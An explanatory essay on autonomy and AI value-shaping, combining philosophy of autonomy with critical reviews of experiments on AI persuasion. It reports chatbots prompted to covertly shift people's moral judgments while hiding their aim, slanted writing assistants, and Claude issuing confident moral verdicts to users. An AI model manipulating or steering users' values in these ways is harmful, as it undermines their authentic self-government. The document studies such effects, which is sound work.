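# Whether Respect for Human Autonomy Limits How AI Systems May Shape People's Values

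## What do autonomy, values and value-shaping mean?

People ask AI systems many of the questions they used to ask friends, relatives or clergy, such as how to deal with a colleague, whether to have children, or what they owe an ageing parent. The answers can change what they care about. Value-shaping is any such effect of an AI system on a person's values, whether or not anybody intends it. Autonomy is a person's capacity and authority to govern their own life by values they can endorse as their own. Whether and where respect for autonomy limits value-shaping is partly a question for moral philosophy and partly one for psychology and AI engineering.

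Guidelines for AI developers often appeal to autonomy but mean different things by it. Prunkl (2023) points out in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* that the European Commission's expert group on AI interprets respect for autonomy as a ban on unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, while other documents interpret it as human control over machines. A rule against online manipulation, for example, would not give a passenger authority over a driverless car.

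One example can illustrate most of the concepts. Suppose that Ana, a hospital pharmacist, is offered a better job in another city, but her partner cannot leave for at least two years. She talks the decision through with an AI assistant over a fortnight. On the first evening she leans towards staying, because the relationship matters more to her than rank or pay. On the last evening she accepts the offer, having come to think of herself as someone who puts her work first. Nobody has threatened her or lied to her, and the company that built the assistant has no interest in where she lives. Have the conversations affected her autonomy?

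### Competence and authenticity

Most philosophers divide self-government into two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls competency and authenticity conditions. Competence includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense her own. Ana would lack competence if panic about the deadline kept her from working out what the new salary would buy. If she reasoned without error but from an ambition someone else had instilled in her, she would lack authenticity.

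In *Autonomy by Design*, a study of AI tools that support decisions, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) add metacognition to the list of competences, meaning a person's sense of when she has good reason to be confident and when she ought to doubt. Pilots and radiologists learn the warning signs of a failing machine, but AI systems mostly lack such signs, so their users do not know when to stop relying on them and start checking. Buijsman and colleagues nevertheless regard damage to authenticity as the more serious risk, because people find altered values harder to notice and repair than a lost skill. If Ana now asks herself whether her ambition is a good thing, for example, the ambition itself will influence her answer.

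Autonomy concerns whether Ana's desires are her own, whereas freedom concerns whether she can act on them. The Encyclopedia entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal standing of a responsible adult, from ideal autonomy, a condition of full authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Neither notion fits this case very well. Ana never had ideal autonomy, because parents, schools and advertisers had already shaped her, and she keeps basic autonomy unless the assistant incapacitates her. The case instead raises doubts about her autonomy with respect to one value, which philosophers call local autonomy. An addicted smoker can lack local autonomy over her smoking while she governs the rest of her life well enough. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* that manipulation can wrong a person by failing to treat her as autonomous, even when it leaves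 her general ability to run her life intact.

### Procedural, substantive and relational accounts

Philosophers disagree about what makes a value a person's own. Procedural accounts base the answer on how she holds her values or came to hold them, whatever their content. Harry Frankfurt's version uses a hierarchy of desires. Ana has a first-order desire to take the job. If she also wants that desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has a second-order volition, and she acts freely if she identifies with it wholeheartedly. Frankfurt would ask whether Ana wants her ambition to move her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he meant this as an account of free will, and writers on autonomy adopted it.

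The word "identify" is ambiguous, and both readings cause problems. If it means only acknowledging a desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with her craving. But if it means approving of the desire, people fail to identify with many traits that are plainly theirs. Outside pressure may also have produced the second-order desire, which would then need the backing of a third-order desire, and so on in a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* adds the problem of manipulation, in which a hypnotist implants both the desire and its endorsement, and the victim still passes the test. This last objection is the most relevant to AI, since an assistant that spends two weeks discussing with Ana what sort of person she is could affect both levels at once.

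Gerald Dworkin answered this difficulty by adding a second condition. As Vice (1999) summarizes his view in *Personal Autonomy*, a person must identify with her desires and values after critical reflection, and she must also have procedural independence, meaning that no influence has made this identification alien to her. Dworkin later stopped requiring that she identify with her desires and required, among other things, that she be able to ask whether she does. He would ask what influenced Ana's approval of her new ambition and whether she can still question it. The condition is surely right but incomplete, because the dispute is over which influences make an approval alien, and the condition leaves that open.

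John Christman judges whether a desire is authentic by how it developed. In his early version, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. His later test is non-alienation, which means that if she reflected critically on how the desire arose, she would neither judge it negatively nor feel repelled by it. Her reflection must be sustained, take place in varied conditions and be free of distortion. Christman would ask whether Ana, after reading back through the fortnight's conversations at leisure, still recognised the ambition as hers. Ana could nearly carry out this test because chatbot conversations, unlike a childhood, leave a transcript, although it would not show her what the assistant left out.

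Paul Benson objects to Christman's test with the example of an eighteen-year-old student who excels in everything but feels worthless because she does not have "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had fully understood how she acquired them. The test therefore counts these values as her own, though they seem the least her own. The test is still useful, because Prunkl infers from it that watching what users do is not enough to tell whether a system is manipulative; one has to find out whether they endorse their decisions on reflection.

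Cases like the student's have led other philosophers to substantive accounts, on which autonomy requires certain values or attitudes. On strong versions, a preference for subservience cannot be autonomous, however it was formed. Weaker versions require an attitude such as self-respect. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath 1998) describes a related approach on which an autonomous person must be able to revise her values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones. Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant. He endorses his father's values without reservation, and his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong.

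Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife is closer to Ana's case. She moves to a new city for her husband's career and considers her own friendships insignificant by comparison. Suppose Ana had refused the offer because she thought her work counted for nothing next to her partner's. A defender of a substantive account would ask whether her decision expressed the self-respect that self-government requires, and might well conclude that it did not. Marilyn Friedman, a proceduralist, would allow that such a choice can be autonomous if it reflects what the woman really cares about, though less so than the choice of someone who rejects such norms. If deference to a partner is incompatible with autonomy, an assistant that talked Ana out of it might increase her autonomy by means that Christman would condemn. Proceduralists reply that defenders of substantive accounts confuse ruling oneself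 with ruling oneself correctly, and so invite paternalism, which is interference with a person's choices or values for her own good and without her consent.

Relational accounts start from the fact that people acquire and exercise autonomy among other people. Some treat good relationships as causes of autonomy, but Marina Oshana treats them as part of what autonomy is. She holds that an autonomous person has actual power over the main decisions of her life, and that no inner state can make up for lacking that power. She would ask whether Ana could refuse the job, or leave her partner, without losing her home and income. Oshana also accepts that a successful, independent woman who longs to submit to a controlling husband is autonomous, even though she is alienated from the life she leads.

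Rubel and colleagues decline to choose between Christman and Oshana because both recognise much the same wrongs and differ in how they explain them. That is sensible for their own subject, automated systems that make decisions about people, but it works less well for value-shaping. Ana has money, options and a partner who would forgive her either way, so Oshana's conditions hold throughout the fortnight. Only a theory that considers the history of her values can account for the possibility that something has gone wrong.

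### Values and preferences

A preference ranks particular options, as when Ana prefers a new job to her present one. A value is a lasting principle about what matters, and it guides her judgment in many situations, from how she votes to how she spends a free Sunday. The same preference can serve different values. Ana might take the job for the rank or for the money to support her parents, and an observer who sees only the signed contract cannot tell which. Preferences can also change while values stay the same. An offer to work from home might change which job Ana prefers without changing her view that love matters more than career.

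Psychologists often measure values using a theory Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He distinguished ten basic values. Nearly everyone cares about nearly all of them to some degree, but people rank them differently. Using surveys from many countries, he arranged the values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values tend to conflict when a person has to decide. The circle divides into four higher-order values.

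| Higher-order value | Basic values | Opposite | In Ana's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation | An unfamiliar city, more say over her work |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence | Rank, salary, reputation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change | A settled home, her family's expectations |
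| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement | Her partner's welfare, fair access to medicines |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. In a typical questionnaire, people read short portraits of someone who cares about a particular goal and rate how much that person is like them. Researchers then usually subtract each respondent's average rating, so that the scores show priorities rather than a tendency to rate everything highly. So if Ana's self-enhancement score rises, it has risen relative to her other values, and the theory predicts that her self-transcendence score will tend to fall.

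Such a measurement can show that her values changed, but not that she lost any autonomy, since people also change how they rank their values through experience, argument and love. A change is called legitimate value change when the process behind it respects the person's self-determination, and a person's position on the circle doesn't show what that process was.

### Coercion, manipulation, nudging and persuasion

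The processes differ in how they treat a person's reasoning. Coercion works by threat. Rubel and colleagues describe an employer who tells a worker to put in unpaid hours or lose the job. The worker does prefer to keep the job, but the choice is not autonomous because the employer has illegitimately narrowed the options. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons she can assess and reject, as when Ana's assistant points out that the relocation allowance ends after a year.

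A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or making any much harder or more expensive to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in 2008. If the assistant drafts an acceptance letter before Ana has asked for one, it nudges her to accept. People disagree about whether nudging respects autonomy, because a default often works through inertia, which isn't much of a reason to move to another city.

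Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often without her noticing. The assistant would manipulate Ana if it detected from her messages that she fears her father's contempt, then brought him up whenever she wavered. Theorists disagree over whether manipulation must be intentional. Buijsman and colleagues contrast accounts based on the influencer's intentions with accounts based on carelessness. The difference matters for AI because a developer may have no intentions toward Ana but still have failed to check how the assistant affects people like her. *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) cites Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock's view that a person can be manipulated and fully autonomous at the same time. If they are right, some manipulation is wrong for other reasons, and a limit based on autonomy alone will not cover it.

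An act is paternalistic because of its justification, rather than the technique it uses. An assistant that hid the job offer's extended deadline from Ana to spare her a painful separation would therefore be both deceptive and paternalistic.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. They propose "ought-to-be" norms, which state what such systems should be like and give designers and users the duty to make them that way. Saying that a system respects Ana's autonomy is then shorthand for saying that its makers have built it as they should.

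### How an AI system can affect values

Argument is the most open way to shape values. Ana can ask why a career should matter so much and change her mind because the assistant makes a good case. Selection and framing are less visible. The assistant's answer may be entirely true and still open with salary, describe the relationship under "risks" and omit the friends she would leave behind. Selection also affects what people come to want. The political theorist Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people unconsciously fit them to the options within reach, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot get are not worth having. If Ana sees the same three options every evening, she may come to want one of them.

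These routes are more effective when people are uncertain. Buijsman and colleagues cite Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane's argument that people turn to an AI system when they are curious and open to learning, and that what they take in then is hard to change afterwards. Users may not notice this influence. In one experiment on slanted writing assistants, most participants missed the slant.

Flattery can shape a person's values without any argument. An assistant that calls Ana brave whenever she mentions the new job, and wise whenever she mentions her partner, rewards whatever she said last. Her passing moods may become convictions because the assistant praises them.

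A system can also take over the value judgment itself. Ana may go from asking what the new city is like to asking whether her work or her relationship matters more, and then adopt the answer. Buijsman and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who lets software cut 250 applicants to five or six for interview. She believes in treating candidates fairly, but the software may have applied a standard she would reject. Her values have not changed at that point, but she is no longer using them to choose whom to interview. Over time, the habit of handing over such judgments can also weaken competence. In a study of students who reviewed each other's work, those who had used AI prompts wrote shorter and more generic comments once the prompts were removed.

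Small effects matter when they are repeated across millions of users. A friend who overrates careers influences a handful of people, and their other friends correct for it. If one assistant with the same slant advises ten million people on career decisions and tips one in a hundred, it alters 100,000 decisions, though each conversation may seem normal. The slant will also affect some groups more than others. Buijsman and colleagues note findings that ChatGPT tends to align with American norms and opinions, and they expect people from other cultures to be at greater risk of absorbing values that conflict with their own commitments.

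### Value alignment and RLHF

Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values or preferences, and the two can differ. A system aligned with Ana's preferences would help her with whatever she asks for tonight, while a system aligned with her values would also give weight to what she has cared about for years, even when tonight's request conflicts with it. Her partner, the developer and the law also have claims on how the system behaves, and these may conflict with hers or with each other.

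Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common alignment method. In its standard form, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly, typically with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The method records a preference between two texts at one moment. The formula has no term for the rater's lasting values, or for any effect an earlier answer may have had on those values.

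So autonomy raises two questions about Ana's assistant. The first is whether it should serve the values she held on the first evening, those she held on the last, or in some respects other people's. The second is how, if at all, it is permitted to shape her values in the meantime.

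## Do AI systems change what people value?

Several large experiments have found that AI systems can change people's opinions. It is less clear whether these systems change values, because an opinion or preference can shift while the values behind it stay the same, and most experiments cannot distinguish the two kinds of change. When researchers did use a values questionnaire, they found a shift that had faded by the participants' next task.

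### Opinions and donations

An AI assistant can shift people's opinions by finishing their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two used an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused. A hidden instruction made one version's suggestions favour social media and the other's oppose it. In early trials, the suggestions drifted towards the writer's own view if she argued for it firmly, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the assigned side.

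*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people with a slanted writing assistant were twice as likely as people without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to share the assistant's opinion in a survey afterwards. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong to find out what was possible, and they chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so the result is weak evidence of how much an ordinary product moves its users. They call the effect latent persuasion, because a model can favour one view by accident and influence its users without anyone composing a message.

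*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) later extended the result to more divisive issues, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) notes that most participants were unaware of the influence and that warnings did not reduce it. The interactive assistant also moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text.

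The failure of the warnings is awkward for anyone who hopes to protect autonomy by disclosure. A label that tells users about a slant is cheap and leaves them free to use the product, but here it did not help them discount what they read. (People may still resist influence that they catch in the act, which is a different matter from hearing in general terms that an assistant is biased.)

In open argument, AI systems are now more persuasive than very good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about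 a non-political topic, ordinary members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, while the AI systems raised it by about 13.

Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Debaters whom the AI had beaten then practised against it in two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. After the coaching, they still finished about four points behind the AI.

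The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provided. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that many participants changed their minds because they read more claims about what a policy would do. Someone who cares about poor families may start to support a tax after learning that it would help them, without caring about them any more or less. A rating of agreement cannot distinguish this kind of change from a change in values, so these experiments are evidence about attitudes rather than values.

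The last experiment measured behaviour. AI systems raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. But a donation is ambiguous in the same way. The donor may have come to value generosity more, or the conversation may have reminded her of a value she already held.

### Verdicts on right and wrong

Moral judgments are closer to values than opinions on tax are. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and showed each of them eight minor wrongs. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly, and in another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they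 talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it made small talk, such as whether cats are better than dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

The prompt described the persuading chatbot as a neutral "dialogue coach" and told it to influence the rating subtly without revealing the direction. The chatbot was to make a participant stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role, or more lenient by bringing up motives, pressure and the chance to put things right. These are ordinary moral considerations, and the chatbot presented them mostly as questions. The influence looks like manipulation because the chatbot hid its aim.

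The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had first rated the act above 5, and for strictness if she had rated it below 5. If she had rated it exactly 5, the direction was random. Only 26 of the 47 people who completed the follow-up had given a rating low enough to be pushed towards strictness, so Teng and colleagues analysed those 26 separately and then compared leniency with small talk in the whole group.

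| Chatbot's aim | Participants | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient | The same 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk | The same 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| More lenient | All 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk | All 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both pushes moved ratings in the intended direction. Ratings rose by a point and a quarter on average after the push towards strictness and fell by half a point in the larger group after the push towards leniency. Teng and colleagues also say that the effect grew stronger over the fortnight. The standardised effect sizes did grow, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly in either direction, so it is safer to say that the ratings stayed the same.

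However, regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Any rating contains some chance. A participant who would usually give the manager a 7 may give him an 8 because she is in a bad mood, and next time she will probably give something nearer to 7. Teng and colleagues had the chatbot try to lower high ratings and raise low ones, so chance alone would have moved both in those directions. The steady average in the small-talk rounds does not rule this out, because those rounds mixed high and low first ratings, and a fall in the high ones can cancel a rise in the low ones.

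The study's summary measure, a "persuasion index", has the same weakness. In the persuasion rounds, the index counts every proportional move towards the chatbot's goal as positive, whether up or down, but in the small-talk rounds it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Some gap between the two would therefore appear even if the chatbot had no effect. Straight after the conversations, the index was 0.087 in the persuasion rounds and −0.020 in the small-talk rounds. Two weeks later, it was 0.158 and 0.030.

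Teng and colleagues addressed this difficulty in a supplement. They split the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below 5, then compared each group with the persuasion ratings that began on the same side. Neither group of small-talk ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while the persuasion ratings did. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045). This is reasonable evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect.

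The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the ratings lowered by persuasion held steady, while small-talk ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, though no chatbot had argued about those acts. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the same result means that the comparison ratings were moving toward the persuaded ones. Small-talk ratings that had begun low also rose somewhat, and for low ratings the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.120). Showing persistence would require comparing the whole change from the first rating to the third in both groups, but the supplement compares only the second with the third. It is quite possible that the chatbot caused some of the two-week change, but how much is unknown.

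Another weakness is that both pushes led towards the middle of the scale. Five minutes of discussion with any sensible partner might move ratings the same way, by reminding severe judges of mitigating circumstances and lenient ones of the victims. A comparison with small talk about pets cannot rule this out. Teng and colleagues could have dealt with both this problem and regression to the mean by choosing the direction of the push at random for every act, regardless of the first rating.

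The title refers to moral values, but participants judged eight particular acts. A participant may judge the manager less harshly because she can now imagine why he did it, while caring about fairness exactly as much as before. If she had come to care less about fairness, one might expect her to want less punishment for him too. The overall effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved was modest after the conversation and absent two weeks later. Teng and colleagues suggest that this was because their prompt targeted immorality and did not mention punishment. That is plausible, but it makes the effect look narrower than a change in values would be.

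They also report that participants found the persuading chatbot and the small-talk chatbot equally likeable and convincing, and infer from this that the influence went unnoticed. This does not follow, because a person can see what a chatbot is arguing for and still find it likeable and convincing.

### Value priorities

Rahman and colleagues measured values themselves, and did not instruct their chatbots to persuade. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for three strangers whose dilemmas, taken from Reddit posts, set their own interests against ties to other people. In the first, which resembles Ana's, someone could take a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner likes the city they live in now. In the second, a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away. In the third, an 18-year-old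 wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.

Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice, three groups of fifty people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate any value, recommend an action or settle the question. A fourth group used the same screen to read a fixed text about the dilemma that the researchers had compiled from all three models' output. This is a far stricter comparison than small talk, because all four groups saw AI-written considerations about the same dilemma.

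After each piece of advice, participants completed a third of a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, with no item repeated. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating and then calculated a score for personal focus:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

The weights 4 and 3 reflect the number of questions on each value. A score of zero means a person gives equal weight to her own interests and her relations with others, and a positive score means she gives more weight to her own interests. The effect of a conversation is the change in this score from the first dilemma to the second, minus the change among people who only read the text.

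All four groups began on the social side of zero. After the conversations, the score, from a questionnaire with a 1-to-6 scale, rose by 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than among the readers, 0.38 more in the Claude group and 0.31 more in the Gemini group. Dividing these differences by the spread of scores at the start gives effect sizes of d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, which are small to medium by the usual conventions. According to Rahman and colleagues, effects of about this size are typical of experiments that try to change people's values by naming or challenging particular ones.

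Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. Participants' raw ratings for self-transcendence, which includes concern for others, hardly changed. But they rated most values a little higher and self-enhancement higher still, so concern for others fell only in relative terms.

By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the people who had talked with an AI differed from the reading group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none of these differences was significant. About a third of the narrowing occurred because the readers' own scores kept rising slowly. With fifty people in each group, the study could also have missed a lasting effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points. Late in the study, the people who had talked with an AI came to differ less from one another in how sharply they ranked their values, though not in which values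 they put first. Rahman and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

A partner that recommends nothing can still move people in one direction through which considerations it mentions and how long it dwells on them. Rahman and colleagues think the most likely cause is a slant that the major models share towards the priorities of rich Western societies, such as autonomy and achievement. Other researchers have found such a slant in what models write, but this experiment did not vary it, so the explanation is still a conjecture. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading and required people to type out their thoughts. Perhaps extra reflection on a dilemma about somebody's career brings achievement to mind more, whoever the partner is.

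Neither the participants nor a reader of their advice would easily have noticed the shift. People's ratings of the AI did not predict how far they moved. Their advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But advice from different people did not become more alike, so a check for uniform answers, which researchers often use to look for AI's influence on a population, would not have detected it.

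The two experiments had different results on how long such influence lasts, but the longer-lasting effect came from the less demanding test. Teng and colleagues asked again about the same eight acts, so participants could recall an argument about the manager, or simply remember their last answer and repeat it. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions, which could reveal only a change general enough to carry over from one case to another. The chatbot in Hong Kong also argued for a conclusion, which is easier to retain than a slight difference in emphasis. Regression to the mean could have exaggerated the durability of the Hong Kong result, whereas Rahman and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, and adjusting for their starting scores left the shift unchanged. To find out whether the two kinds of influence differ in duration, researchers would have to ask the same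 people both kinds of question after the same interval.

If values are lasting principles, a shift that fades within the hour changes which values a person applies at the time, not the values themselves. Such a shift can still matter. If Ana accepts the job on an evening when ambition weighs more with her than usual, her priorities may be back to normal by the weekend, but she will still have resigned from her old post. One conversation also doesn't show what daily use would do. Values can shift for longer than an hour. Rahman and colleagues cite a half-hour exercise designed to make people care more about others, and its effects were detectable four weeks later. They leave open whether repeated small shifts add up or wear off as people get used to the system. Their participants were also advising strangers, and the effect could be larger or smaller when people face the dilemma themselves.

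### Conversations outside the laboratory

In everyday use, some people ask AI systems to settle their personal dilemmas. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for what it calls situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions are out of line with those values. The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her to rank economic needs above a landscape she treasures, or draft a public comment that does not express what she thinks.

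A transcript rarely reveals a person's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for disempowerment. The potential for value-judgment distortion arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI. It is mild if she occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on moral questions but still decides for herself. It is moderate if she regularly treats the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether she is a good person. It is severe if she systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI and says that she trusts no other guidance.

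Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the research, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the reported rate, about 48,000 of those would have severe potential for distorted value judgments.

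In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked Claude to judge whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was manipulation. Claude often replied with a confident judgment of someone's character, and users rarely objected. Unlike participants in the Hong Kong experiment, who did not know about the chatbot's goal, these users gave up the judgment willingly, and Claude made it for them when it could have asked what they thought.

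Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the rise, because the rates also went up within the riskiest topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. The people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also attract fewer complaints about simple errors, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

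Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Approval was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgment or action had actually been distorted, though this is partly because regret counted as one of the signs. Approval did not fall in this way among users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A thumbs up applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more reserved answer. The pattern still matters to developers who train models on user approval. As a first check, Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts and used one of the models that score answers during Claude's training to choose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers. This did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

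Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four authors work there, and Claude models filtered the conversations, graded them and summarised the patterns. The company has an interest in low numbers, although it also published a rising trend and a link with user approval, neither of which is flattering. A Claude model may also miss a moral judgment in an answer because it would have made the same judgment itself. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's grades with human ones, and more than 95 per cent fell within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. They have published their grading prompts, so other companies can repeat the study on their own systems, but the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot check the counts.

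Even if every count is right, the figures do not show how often Claude changes anyone's values. A man can ask twenty times whether he was wrong to shout at his brother and ignore every answer. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of real effects, such as regret or action on a false belief. In the December conversations, they found apparent distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent, of actions in 0.018 per cent, and of value judgments in none. The lack of distorted value judgments is weak evidence of safety, because the method detects one only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really changed would probably judge the change by their new values, and might well be pleased with it.

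The grading could also miss influence altogether. A conversation counts as having no potential for value-judgment distortion if the assistant helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. Rahman and colleagues instructed their thinking partners to behave in much the same way, but their participants' priorities still shifted.

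## Do people resist values imposed on them?

People often resist influence that they experience as pressure, and sometimes they move in the opposite direction. But the best-known experiments on this effect were small, and a much larger one did not show it. Governments have also managed to instil values in large numbers of people. Resistance seems to depend on whether people notice that someone is imposing a value on them, and on whether they have other values and other people to turn to.

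### Reactance and internalisation

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people feel one of their freedoms is threatened, they want to restore it, an urge he called reactance. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* (Hachaturyan, Adam et al., 2021) breaks the process into four elements. For example, a woman believes she is free to decide how much sugar she eats. Her doctor threatens this freedom by telling her she must cut down. She then feels reactance, which researchers usually measure as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, and she may restore the freedom by buying a cake.

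She may feel this even if she agrees with the doctor. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) explain in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* that people also want to be free to change their minds or to take no position at all, so a message can provoke someone who agrees with it and would benefit from following it. They also describe two motives unrelated to freedom. Some people are reluctant to change, and others suspect that the speaker is deceiving them. A person who rejects a chatbot's moral advice may be defending her autonomy, avoiding change or guarding against deception, and the rejection alone does not show which.

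Reactance theory explains why people push a value away. Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, also explains how they take one up. It places motives on a scale from external pressure to full internalisation, the process by which a value first urged from outside becomes a person's own. Suppose that Ana, the hospital pharmacist, learns early in her career to be candid about mistakes:

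| Stage | Why Ana reports a dispensing error |
|---|---|
| External regulation | The hospital disciplines staff who hide errors |
| Introjection | She would feel ashamed if she kept quiet |
| Identification | She believes that reports prevent the next error |
| Integration | Candour fits her other values, and she owns up to mistakes at home too |

Psychologists call the first two motives controlled and the last two autonomous. At the introjected stage, nobody needs to watch Ana any more, but she still experiences the value as pressure. Psychologists also class intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is enjoyable, as autonomous, but they treat it as separate from these four. The theory predicts that Ana will move further along the scale if her managers explain why candour matters, acknowledge that it is hard and leave her some choice in how to practise it. It also predicts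 that threats and shaming will keep her near the start, where her candour lasts only as long as the pressure.

Integration resembles authenticity, the condition that a person's values be her own. But the scale describes how a value fits into a person's life now, not how she came to hold it. If a manager had invented the statistics that convinced Ana, she could still identify with candour and integrate it.

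### Messages against prejudice

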